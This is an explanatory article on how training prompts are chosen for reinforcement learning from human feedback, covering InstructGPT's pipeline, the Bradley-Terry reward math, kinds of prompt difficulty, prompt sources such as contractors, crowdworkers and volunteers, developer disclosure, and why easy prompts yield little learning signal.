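# Choosing the tasks for human feedback training: difficulty, diversity and match to real use

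## How human feedback training uses prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers use RLHF and several related methods to turn such a model into an assistant that answers requests in ways people prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the method's modern form to a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of agents learning to play Atari games. Researchers adapted it to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous at the end of 2022.

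A rater is a person who judges which of the model's answers to a particular request is better. Researchers call this request a prompt or a task. Each judgement applies directly only to answers to that prompt, so if no prompts ask about tax forms, raters give no direct feedback on how to answer such questions.

### One prompt from start to finish

Most later work builds on OpenAI's version of the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this version and the family of models it produced, called InstructGPT. The paper includes sample prompts that imitate real customers' requests, one of which asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose this request goes through the whole pipeline.

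First, a contractor writes a good answer to the prompt, called a demonstration. Developers then adjust the pretrained model to make it more likely to produce that text, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Lambert explains that they usually leave the prompt's words out of the calculation, so the model learns to answer such requests rather than write them. The prompt therefore influences the model at this stage through the answer it calls for.

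The fine-tuned model next generates several answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because generation involves chance. For example, one may offer five distinct ideas, while another repeats the same idea in five wordings. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking contains several preference pairs, which are two answers to one prompt with a record of which the rater preferred. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

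The pairs train a reward model. This is a language model with its output layer replaced so that, given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would like better.

The last stage uses the career request again, this time with no human involved. The language model in training, called the policy, writes a new answer. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization for this step. A penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model makes the policy less likely to learn answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

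A real prompt need not be used in every stage of training. OpenAI assembled a separate dataset for each stage, and Lambert notes that the InstructGPT paper does not document whether any prompts appeared in more than one.

### From choices to scores

The link between a rater's choice and a numerical score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. The model then gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

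P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a coin toss, and larger gaps push the probability towards 1. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing its loss, a penalty that is large when the rater's actual choice was one the reward model had treated as improbable:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

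If the reward model gives the first career answer 1.5 and the second 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does prefer the first answer. It is 1.31 if the rater prefers the second, and training then pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. InstructGPT averaged this loss over all the pairs from one prompt.

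The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Because both answers in a pair normally belong to the same prompt, the loss also leaves open whether a score of 2 on the career question means the same as a score of 2 on a programming question. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift for the whole reward model does not make scores comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, though standard practice does not include them. Anyone who wants to rank prompts by their answers' scores therefore has to consider that those scores may not be comparable.

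Much of the later evidence on choosing prompts comes from two methods derived from this pipeline. One, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each answer's score with the change in its log-probability.

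Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Developers often use GRPO on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer and supply the reward.

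### Where prompts enter

Prompts enter the InstructGPT pipeline at three points, and people do a different amount of work at each.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people add to each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward modelling | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote most of the prompts in the first set, while customers supplied most of the second and all of the third.

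The reward-modelling row understates the volume of data, since each prompt yields at least six pairs. But Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same prompt were so closely correlated that a single pass over a shuffled dataset of all the pairs made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all of a prompt's pairs together. A second ranking of the career answers is therefore much less useful than a ranking of answers to a different request.

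In the last row the prompts carry the whole human contribution. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, the policy maximizes

the average, over prompts x from the training set, of r(x, y), where y is the policy's answer to x

so a kind of request that makes up 40% of the training set gets 40% of the weight in that average. The reward model, for its part, has to score answers that no rater has seen. Its scores have the best support on prompts like those that raters worked on.

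Training recipes have grown since 2022. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and roughly 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Language models now write most of the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Academic studies of preference data find that judgements by language models do about as well as human ones, but Lambert says leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. He also names writing prompts as one of the main jobs left for people, because the prompts set the range of topics a model trains on.

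### Three kinds of difficulty

Researchers call training data "hard" for at least three separate reasons. A simple picture from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* helps distinguish them. In this picture, the true quality of many answers sampled for one prompt follows a bell curve with a mean and a spread.

A prompt is difficult if the current policy answers it badly on average. For example, the policy might solve a competition mathematics problem in only one attempt out of ten, a pass rate of 10%. Open-ended requests have no pass rate, so Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sampled ten answers to each prompt and treated a low mean reward as a sign of difficulty. As a check, they asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of 800 of the prompts. When the prompts were sorted into four difficulty levels, the two methods agreed in more than 85% of cases.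 The measure depends partly on the policy. Difficulty rankings for two policies had a correlation of about 0.68, so many prompts that were hard for one were hard for the other, but there were plenty of exceptions.

Pair difficulty depends on how far apart two particular answers are. The wider the curve, the larger the gap between two randomly drawn answers tends to be (on average about 1.1 times the standard deviation). *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example from a summarization dataset, where annotators split 11 to 11 over one pair of summaries and voted unanimously on another. The task was the same, and only the answers made the first choice harder. Close pairs are common. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about half the pairs in two widely used preference datasets,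 the two answers' scores differed by less than one point. Language models assigned those scores, and people might find close pairs more or less often.

The curve does not show rater difficulty, because that depends on the person judging the answers. One of InstructGPT's sample prompts asks the model to read a paper and report whether it is missing an important citation. If one answer is right and another is wrong, they differ greatly in quality, but a rater who does not know the literature cannot see the difference. Other prompts are hard to judge because the request is unclear, such as a sample prompt that reads, in full, "start with where". OpenAI instructed its raters to infer what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

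InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from close answers and how much from raters who couldn't judge the answers well. Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side only 68.0% of the time, though with 75 comparisons that estimate could easily be off by ten points. The researchers found the choices marked "slightly better" too inconsistent to use and tested models only on those marked "much better", which suggests that close pairs caused a good part of the inconsistency.

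An easy prompt can produce pairs of answers that are hard to compare, and this kind of difficulty is the easiest to overlook. InstructGPT's samples include a question about who built the Statue of Liberty. If a policy answers it correctly 95 times in 100, about 90 of every 100 pairs will contain two correct answers, and the rater must choose on wording, length or tone. A bell-curve model of answer quality doesn't require easy prompts to have a narrow spread, but quality has a ceiling, and when most answers are near it, they can't differ much. Developers who choose simple requests to get clear judgements might therefore get unusually unclear ones, though they could widen the gap by taking one of the answers from a much weaker model. If a policy succeeds only one time in ten, about 81 of every 100 pairs will contain two failures, which can also be hard to compare.

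Published measures do not always make these distinctions. *Anyprefer* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, sorts pairs into four difficulty levels based on both the gap between the answers and the difficulty of the question. A "hard" pair on that scale could be two good replies to a greeting, or a good and a bad proof of a difficult theorem.

Measures of prompt difficulty can contradict each other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in open preference datasets, reward scores for both preferred and rejected answers tended to rise with its measure of query difficulty. Xiao and colleagues instead define high-scoring prompts as easy, and their check against GPT-4o supported that reading. The conflict may come from the answers, since *When Data is the Algorithm* scored answers already in the datasets, while Xiao and colleagues sampled new ones from the policy.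 It may also reflect the weakness noted above, that reward models learn from comparisons within a prompt and have no firm basis for comparing scores across prompts. Claims that hard prompts help or hurt training are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify how difficulty was measured.

### Diversity and representativeness

A developer also has to choose the overall mix of prompts. Diversity is how varied the prompts are. Representativeness is how closely their kinds and proportions match the target distribution, which is the mix of prompts the finished model is meant to serve.

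Making a training set more varied can make it less representative of real use. OpenAI's contractors sorted the prompts in the reward-modelling set, most of which came from customers, into ten categories. Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, brainstorming 11.2% and classification 3.5%. If the goal is to match customers' requests, a training set with 10% in each category would be more varied by this count but less representative, with nearly three times as much classification as it should have and less than a quarter of the generation.

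Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of public language-processing tasks, and found that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of either model. The researchers offered two explanations. The first was that public datasets are unrepresentative, because they favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second was that public datasets lack diversity, because it is hard to collect a wide enough variety of the inputs that real users care about.

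The comparison is uneven because it sets supervised fine-tuning against full RLHF. But the FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than OpenAI's model trained on demonstrations alone, so reinforcement learning cannot be the whole reason for the gap. The experiment does not show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Finding out would require varying the proportions while holding variety fixed, and then doing the reverse.

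Both properties depend on how finely the prompts are sorted. A training set could match all ten of OpenAI's percentages exactly even if all its generation prompts asked for a Facebook advertisement.

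## Where the tasks come from and how they are sampled

The contents of a training set depend on who writes the prompts, what instructions and pay they receive, and which prompts the developer then discards. If one advertising agency supplied most of the prompts, for example, the set could easily be full of requests for Facebook advertisements. A task is submitted if a rater, volunteer or customer thought up the prompt, and assigned if the developer gave it to a rater. The best-documented collections consist mostly of submitted tasks.

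### Starting without customers

When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, it wanted to train on instructions, but customers seldom sent any to the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow them. They tended to write text for the model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a list of baby names that breaks off after the second entry.

OpenAI therefore asked its contractors to write three kinds of first prompts. For "plain" prompts, contractors could think up any task as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as an instruction to identify the sentiment of a tweet, followed by tweets and the right labels. For "user-based" prompts, they wrote requests to fit the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate contractor first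 turned them into vague task descriptions. Only the user-based prompts had any link to real use, and the link was weak because applicants were predicting what they would do and contractors had to guess from the vague descriptions what such a person would type.

OpenAI also turned each few-shot instruction with K examples into K training prompts, each using one example as the question and the other K − 1 as context. The 11,295 contractor-written prompts in the demonstration training set therefore contain fewer than 11,295 different tasks.

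OpenAI released a model trained on this data in early 2021, and customers could then send it instructions. Customers wrote only 1,430 of the demonstration prompts, but 26,584 of the prompts used to train the reward model.

### Sampling customers' prompts

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people type requests to OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI left out production traffic, meaning the requests that customers' own products send, because it could get informed consent more easily on the Playground. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI displayed a notice that it might train future models on their prompts. But people often use such a page for testing, so the prompts can differ from production traffic. A company might type 30 varied test prompts into the Playground and later send a million requests of a single kind through its product.

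Ouyang and colleagues then applied four rules to the prompts.

The first rule removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text, as prompts often do when developers reuse a template. One of InstructGPT's sample prompts describes a sarcastic chatbot called Marv, gives several example exchanges, and ends with a new question. A customer who tried 50 questions on Marv would submit 50 prompts that were identical except for the last line, and the rule kept such batches from filling the dataset. But it compared only the beginnings of prompts. If a customer pasted in a different article each time and ended with "Tl;dr:", the prompts would share no prefix and the rule would remove none of them.

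The second rule limited each user to 200 prompts. Like the prefix check, it was meant to keep the uses diverse. Such a cap can make a large difference. Suppose customers submit 10,000 prompts. An online shop sends 6,000 requests for product descriptions, worded differently enough to pass the prefix check, and 400 other customers send ten prompts each.

| Rule | Shop's prompts | Other prompts | Shop's share |
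|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| 200 per organization | 200 | 4,000 | 4.8% |
| 200 per user, if the shop has 15 equally active users | 3,000 | 4,000 | 43% |

These shares are also the weights the shop's requests would have in reinforcement learning. The last row matters because Ouyang and colleagues give the limit as 200 per user ID in their main text but roughly 200 per organization in their appendix. The difference could be considerable for a large company with many accounts.

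Here too, adding variety can make the sample less representative. If the finished model will receive requests in the original proportions, a cap on each organization gives the shop's requests less than a twelfth of the weight they should have. The cap makes more sense if the developer wants to serve all customers about equally well, or expects future customers to resemble the other 400. But it has no effect on 20 shops that each send 200 requests for product descriptions.

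Customers contributed an average of 5.35 training prompts each to InstructGPT's reward-modelling set, which implies about 5,000 customers. At most 132 of them can have reached the cap of 200 prompts per customer. The cap therefore affected few people directly, but without it those few might have supplied a large part of the data.

Under the third rule, OpenAI put all of a customer's prompts into the same split of the data (training, validation or test). If OpenAI had divided the prompts at random, the test set would have contained more requests from the shop in the example. A model could then have scored well by learning the shop's preferred format, without getting better at serving new customers.

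The last rule removed training prompts that contained personal information, so that the model would not learn sensitive details about customers. This probably made some ordinary tasks rarer, since people who want help with an email or a résumé often paste in names and addresses.

### Raters who write their own prompts

Anthropic had the same crowdworkers write the requests and judge the replies, whereas OpenAI's raters judged replies to other people's requests and had to guess what those people wanted. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how workers chatted with a model and asked for help with any text-based task. At each turn the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so most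 of the workers' messages were follow-ups to something the model had written. The helpfulness data contained about 118,000 comparisons. In a separate project, workers tried to provoke harmful replies.

The workers made up the prompts, so Anthropic influenced the prompts mainly by choosing the workers. It began with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, reviewed the most prolific, and kept those whose dialogues were the most sophisticated and varied. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges, and writing was easier to spot-check than judgement. They later found that they agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, which they considered poor. We can't tell from that figure whether workers chosen in another way would have done better.

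A developer who dismissed workers with low agreement scores would lose some of the most demanding prompts. When Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to compare.

Partway through the project, Anthropic used the messaging service Slack to send its selected workers a list of things to try. The list suggested asking the model to:

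- summarize a text in exactly two bullet points, or rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper article
- answer questions about a long document
- give a very short answer, or a very long one
- write something paragraph by paragraph
- make an angry email full of curse words friendly

These suggestions probably widened the range of tasks. But the number of rewriting requests in the data partly reflects Anthropic's list, so it can't be used to measure what people want from an assistant.

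Anthropic generally discouraged repetition too, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this may have led workers who had done the task many times towards more esoteric conversations. They did not measure this, but it is plausible. A worker who has already asked for a dinner recipe, a cover letter and holiday advice has to invent something new, whereas a real user may want a recipe every week.

How workers were paid also influenced the data. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. Other workers came from Upwork, a freelancing site where Anthropic could pay by the hour, and the researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations there. The selected workers were split about evenly between the two sites, but those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons.

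### Volunteers

OpenAssistant was an open project in which volunteers wrote the prompts and the assistant's replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,000 people took part. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the organizers ran a lottery to decide which ones other volunteers would answer. When they released the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery. Drawing at random keeps the mix of topics roughly as it was, whereas picking favourites would have changed it. Several volunteers then checked each chosen prompt, and the system dropped those they marked as spam or unsuitable.

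The guidelines called for questions that reflected real-life needs, including the kind people might put to a search engine or a specialist, with varied phrasing and some requests that needed specialized knowledge or lateral thinking. They ruled out typing errors, requests without a clear purpose, attempts to get around the assistant's restrictions, and prompts similar to ones the volunteer had already submitted. These rules make the dataset tidier, but they work against the aim of reflecting real-life needs, because people with such needs repeat themselves, misspell words and often don't know quite what they are asking for.

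Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards. They earned more for replies than for prompts because replies took more work, and many of the points depended on other volunteers' ratings. The organizers banned people who pasted in text from ChatGPT, and they also searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". That search probably worked better on replies than on prompts, since a prompt written by ChatGPT would rarely contain such a phrase.

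No one assigned topics, so recruitment strongly influenced the data. The data covers 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The organizers recruited respondents through the project's Discord server, so they may not represent the other volunteers well. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that a future project could reduce the influence of contributors' interests by drawing conversation topics from random Wikipedia pages.

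### Paid experts

Developers now get many of their prompts from professionals hired through specialized firms. One such firm, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* offer clients two arrangements. In one, the client supplies the prompts and the experts only rank the answers. In the other, each expert receives a set of broad topics, writes a prompt on one of them, ranks the answers and explains the ranking. This second arrangement lets the client control how much data it gets on each topic while the expert decides what to ask. The prompts must be clear, correctly spelled and open-ended, and experts should avoid yes/no questions and very specific ones. InstructGPT's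 sample question about the Statue of Liberty would probably break these rules.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes one worker's experience with both submitted and assigned tasks. On the first project, hundreds of contractors invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. The managers did not tell the worker who the client was or what the project was for, so the worker had to imagine the users. After that project ended abruptly, Mercor offered the worker another, rating conversations between a chatbot and real users. Many of those users seemed to be practising their English from Malaysia and Vietnam, a use that contractors inventing questions might easily have missed.

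Working conditions can also affect the prompts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when a task ran over. This gives people a reason to write prompts they can finish quickly. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to do the work. Mint reports that Mercor has caught some contractors doing so.

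The most detailed evidence on pay and instructions comes from an IBM study of data for evaluating models rather than training them. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) asked two groups to hold difficult conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Seven in-house annotators earned an hourly wage and talked to the researchers directly. Another 40 worked for an outside company, were paid for each accepted conversation, and received feedback only through an intermediary.

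In the pilot, both groups asked questions that were too easy, and annotators needed to correct only one or two wrong or incomplete chatbot answers per conversation. The researchers then explained what they meant by difficult and gave examples. Afterwards, the outside group corrected 3.0 answers in an average conversation of 4.2 turns, and the in-house group corrected 7.0 in 7.6 turns. This suggests that people don't write hard prompts by default but can learn to. The difference between the groups could have come from pay, feedback or experience, since the in-house annotators had also generally done this kind of work for longer. The in-house group produced fewer and less diverse conversations in total, but it had only seven annotators.

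The annotators could also withdraw a question if the chatbot answered it correctly straight away. This raises the difficulty, but it makes the collection depend on one model's weaknesses.

### Real work and records of behaviour

Another approach is to collect requests that people made for their own reasons. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from their current or past jobs. Each submission pairs the original request, such as a manager's instructions, with the file the contractor produced. OpenAI provided a tool to help contractors remove private and proprietary information. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* mentions both training and evaluation as purposes, while Hills's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* mentions only evaluation.

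These requests are real, but they may differ from what people ask an AI system. A manager writes to a colleague who already knows the project, and contractors can upload only work they still have and are willing to share.

In *Vela*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built tasks from records of what 100,000 people did on a social media platform, without asking anyone to write a request. The records included what people viewed, searched for, bought, posted, followed and hid. The researchers cut them into long segments, showed the model roughly the first two-thirds of each segment, and withheld the rest. They then used 91 templates to turn each segment into a task with several questions.

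Suppose someone searches for tents for two weeks and then buys one. In a predictive question, the model sees the searches and has to predict what the person will buy. The correct answer comes from the hidden part of the record. In an attribution question, the model sees the purchase and has to explain it, and another language model grades the explanation against a list of criteria. The researchers never asked both questions about the same event, because the attribution question gives away the answer to the predictive one.

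This produced 100,000 tasks, or one per user on average, so no heavy user could dominate as the shop did in the earlier example. The researchers then had a small model try each task four times and kept the tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. A further check on the quality of the training answers left about 75,000 tasks.

These tasks use records of real behaviour, but the researchers chose the questions. Of the 91 templates, 38 concern what people viewed and only two concern what they hid. The platform's users had not asked anyone to predict their next purchase, so the tasks better represent what a recommendation or advertising system has to do than what people ask a chatbot. For consent, OpenAI used a notice on the Playground, whereas here the platform authorized the use of the records. The researchers removed names, contact details and account IDs.

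Supervised fine-tuning on these tasks raised the small model's score on new tasks of the same design from 51.5 to 63.0, and its average on five general benchmarks by 4.0 points. Much of that gain probably came from the answers rather than the tasks, because a far larger model wrote the answers. When the small model was trained on its own best answers to 9,375 tasks, its score on the new tasks rose by only 2.0 points and its general average did not improve. Training it on about 4,700 examples with the larger model's answers raised its score on the new tasks by 7.7 points.

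### What developers disclose

Little is publicly known about how the largest developers choose prompts today. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the documentation for six model families, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The table gives his findings on how prompts were selected.

| Models | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | The InstructGPT procedure from 2022, and nothing further for GPT-4 or later models |
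| Anthropic's Claude | In 2022, workers wrote prompts as they chatted; nothing further since |
| Google's Gemini | For Gemini 1.5, a brief statement that prompts should cover safety policies and use cases |
| Google's Gemma | Nothing |
| Meta's Llama | For Llama 2, raters wrote a prompt and then compared two answers; for Llama 4, language models helped select "high-quality" prompts |
| Alibaba's Qwen | For Qwen2, software tagged existing prompts by topic and intent; developers selected for diversity and complexity, then generated harder versions |

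Even the more informative entries are incomplete. Chalkidis could not tell whether Alibaba used its procedure for the prompts in its preference data or only in other stages of training. He calls prompt selection "under-documented" given how much it affects the results, and found that the most detailed accounts date from 2022 and 2023. He suggests reasons besides secrecy for the decline in detail: developers now devote their reports to new capabilities, may have changed little about how they collect human feedback, and rely more on model-generated data.

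Outside researchers studying how prompts affect training therefore have to work mostly with open datasets or with descriptions of models that developers have long since replaced.

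## Why tasks that are too easy add little signal

People who invent tasks for a model often start with easy ones, as both groups of annotators did in IBM's pilot. Easy tasks still cost money to write and take time to judge, and the model may learn almost nothing from the judgements. With preference pairs, two good answers are hard to tell apart, and in reinforcement learning, answers with equal rewards give the algorithm nothing to compare. Easy tasks still have some value despite these problems.

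### When both answers are good

Most policies can answer InstructGPT's question about who built the Statue of Liberty, so a rater comparing two answers to it is often choosing almost at random.

Suppose one answer is slightly better worded, and raters would choose it 55% of the time. Write p for this true preference rate and n for the number of independent judgements. The observed share of votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the true rate. Researchers often require a difference of two standard errors before they rule out chance. The difference from 50% reaches that size when

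n = 4p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

At p = 0.55 this gives about 400 judgements. If raters would choose the better answer 75% of the time, 12 are enough.

| Raters choosing the better answer | Gap in score | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | about 400 |
| 60% | 0.41 | about 100 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 12 |
| 90% | 2.20 | a handful |

The figure of 400 is lenient, because in about half of such samples the better answer would get less than 55% of the votes and miss the threshold.

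Developers collect only one or two judgements on each of many pairs of answers, and the reward model pools them by learning what the preferred answers have in common. Pooling works well if the same small advantage, such as clearer wording, keeps recurring, but less well if the advantage varies between pairs, such as brevity in one and a friendly tone in the next.

Raters' biases also affect close pairs more. For example, raters might slightly prefer long answers, by 0.3 on the score scale, when the better answer is the shorter one. If the true gap is 0.2, this bias reverses the majority, and only 48% of raters choose the better answer. If the gap is 2.2, the bias only lowers the share from 90% to 87%.

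Meta's data for Llama 2 shows that close pairs are much harder to predict. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, asked raters to say how much better their chosen answer was, on a four-level scale. On new helpfulness comparisons, the reward model picked the same answer as the rater 80.7% of the time when the rater had called it "significantly better". The figure fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure. Even a good reward model might score this low on the last group, because if raters themselves would split 55 to 45 on such pairs, no model could do better than about 55%.

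### When one answer is obviously worse

If one of the two answers came from a much weaker model, raters would agree almost every time, but the reward model would soon learn little more from their judgements.

The size of each training step depends on the reward model's prediction error. If P is the probability that it gave to the rater's actual choice, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap has size

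1 − P

When a reward model scores two responses equally, it gives the one the human preferred a probability of P = 0.5, and the judgement pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − P = 0.5. Once the model correctly gives the preferred response a probability of 99%, the strength is 0.01, so it takes 50 such judgements to push as hard as one did at P = 0.5. The full gradient also depends on how the scores respond to each parameter, but 1 − P multiplies all of it. The same factor appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), where it limits how much the policy itself learns from a pair.

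Obvious pairs are worth collecting early, when the reward model still gets them wrong, but they can do harm later. If a rater clicks the wrong button on a pair where the reward model is 99% confident of the right answer, the error is 0.99, and that one mistake shifts the reward model as much as 99 correct judgements on similar pairs would shift it the other way.

Meta tried to get more signal from the clear pairs by subtracting a margin from the gap before calculating the loss. The margin was larger when the two answers differed more, so the reward model had to score them further apart. In the stronger version, it was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for the weakest rating. A margin of 3 raises the error at a gap of 4.6 from 0.01 to about 0.17. Accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs, and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the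 gains had shrunk as its dataset grew.

### The noisiest judgements carry the most information

It might seem to follow that near-ties are the worst pairs to collect. But by a standard statistical measure they are the best.

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, here the true gap between two answers. For one judgement, it equals the variance of the prediction error of a reward model that already has the right gap. That error is 1 − p when the rater chooses the better answer, which happens with probability p, and −p otherwise. The two cases average out to zero, and the variance is

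p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, one comparison gives p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in reward between two responses, where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first. This is highest, at 0.25, when raters are evenly split, which is also when the labels are noisiest. It falls to 0.19 when 75% agree and about 0.01 when 99% agree.

The sigmoid curve is steepest at a gap of zero. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 moves the preference rate from 50% to 73%, which 100 judgements would easily reveal. Raising it from 4.6 to 5.6 moves the rate from 99.0% to 99.6%, which 100 judgements probably wouldn't reveal. If nearly everyone prefers one answer, their votes can't show whether it is much better or very much better.

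This information is about the size of the gap, however, and a developer often cares more about which answer is better. After 100 judgements of a near-tie, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2. That is precise, but if the true gap is also 0.2, the developer still can't be confident which answer is ahead. The ratio of the gap to its standard error is

gap × √(n p(1 − p))

and it is largest at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of raters agree. For finding out which answer is better, then, the best pairs are clear without being completely obvious.

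Near-ties are more useful when the reward model wrongly scores one answer much higher than the other. Suppose it scores a padded answer 2 points above an equally good short one, which predicts that 88% of raters will prefer the padded answer. If raters split evenly, the prediction is 38 percentage points too high, and training narrows the false gap in scores. An easy question can provide this correction with little effort, since both answers are right and differ only in length.

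### Groups with identical rewards

With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an easy prompt can produce no learning signal. If the policy answers a question eight times and a program marks all eight answers correct, every reward equals the group's mean, so the gradient from the rewards is zero. The prompt then changes the policy only if the developer also penalizes it for drifting from an earlier version.

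Suppose the policy has a pass rate of p and its K answers are independent. A group has identical rewards if all K answers succeed or all K fail, so the probability is

p^K + (1 − p)^K

as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal |
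|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 75% or 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help, but they take more compute. Generating answers is already the most time-consuming part of this kind of training. Gholipour and colleagues report that it takes from about half to over 90% of the time of each training step, and a group with no signal takes as long to generate as any other of the same length.

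The same logic applies when people rank answers. If a policy answers correctly 95% of the time, only about 10% of pairs contain at least one wrong answer, compared with about 37% of sets of nine.

The table is symmetrical, so a prompt that the policy nearly always fails wastes as many groups as one it nearly always solves. But the policy may later begin to solve the first prompt, while it has almost finished learning the second. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SRPO that, at the end of each pass through the data, drops the prompts whose answers were all correct and keeps those whose answers were all wrong.

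Partial credit also helps more with hard prompts than with easy ones. A Sudoku experiment in *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave wrong solutions some reward for each correct cell. Eight wrong solutions can then receive different rewards and produce a gradient, while eight perfect solutions still produce none because they all receive the same reward.

Even in a mixed group, the signal shrinks as the prompt gets easier. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages in a group (each answer's reward minus the mean) have a total size of

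2K × s(1 − s)

where s is the share of successes. In a group of eight, this is 4 with four successes and 1.75 with seven. The expression s(1 − s) looks like the one for rater judgements, but it measures something different. There the spread came from raters who disagreed about the same two answers. Here it comes from real differences between answers, and a reliable checker adds no noise.

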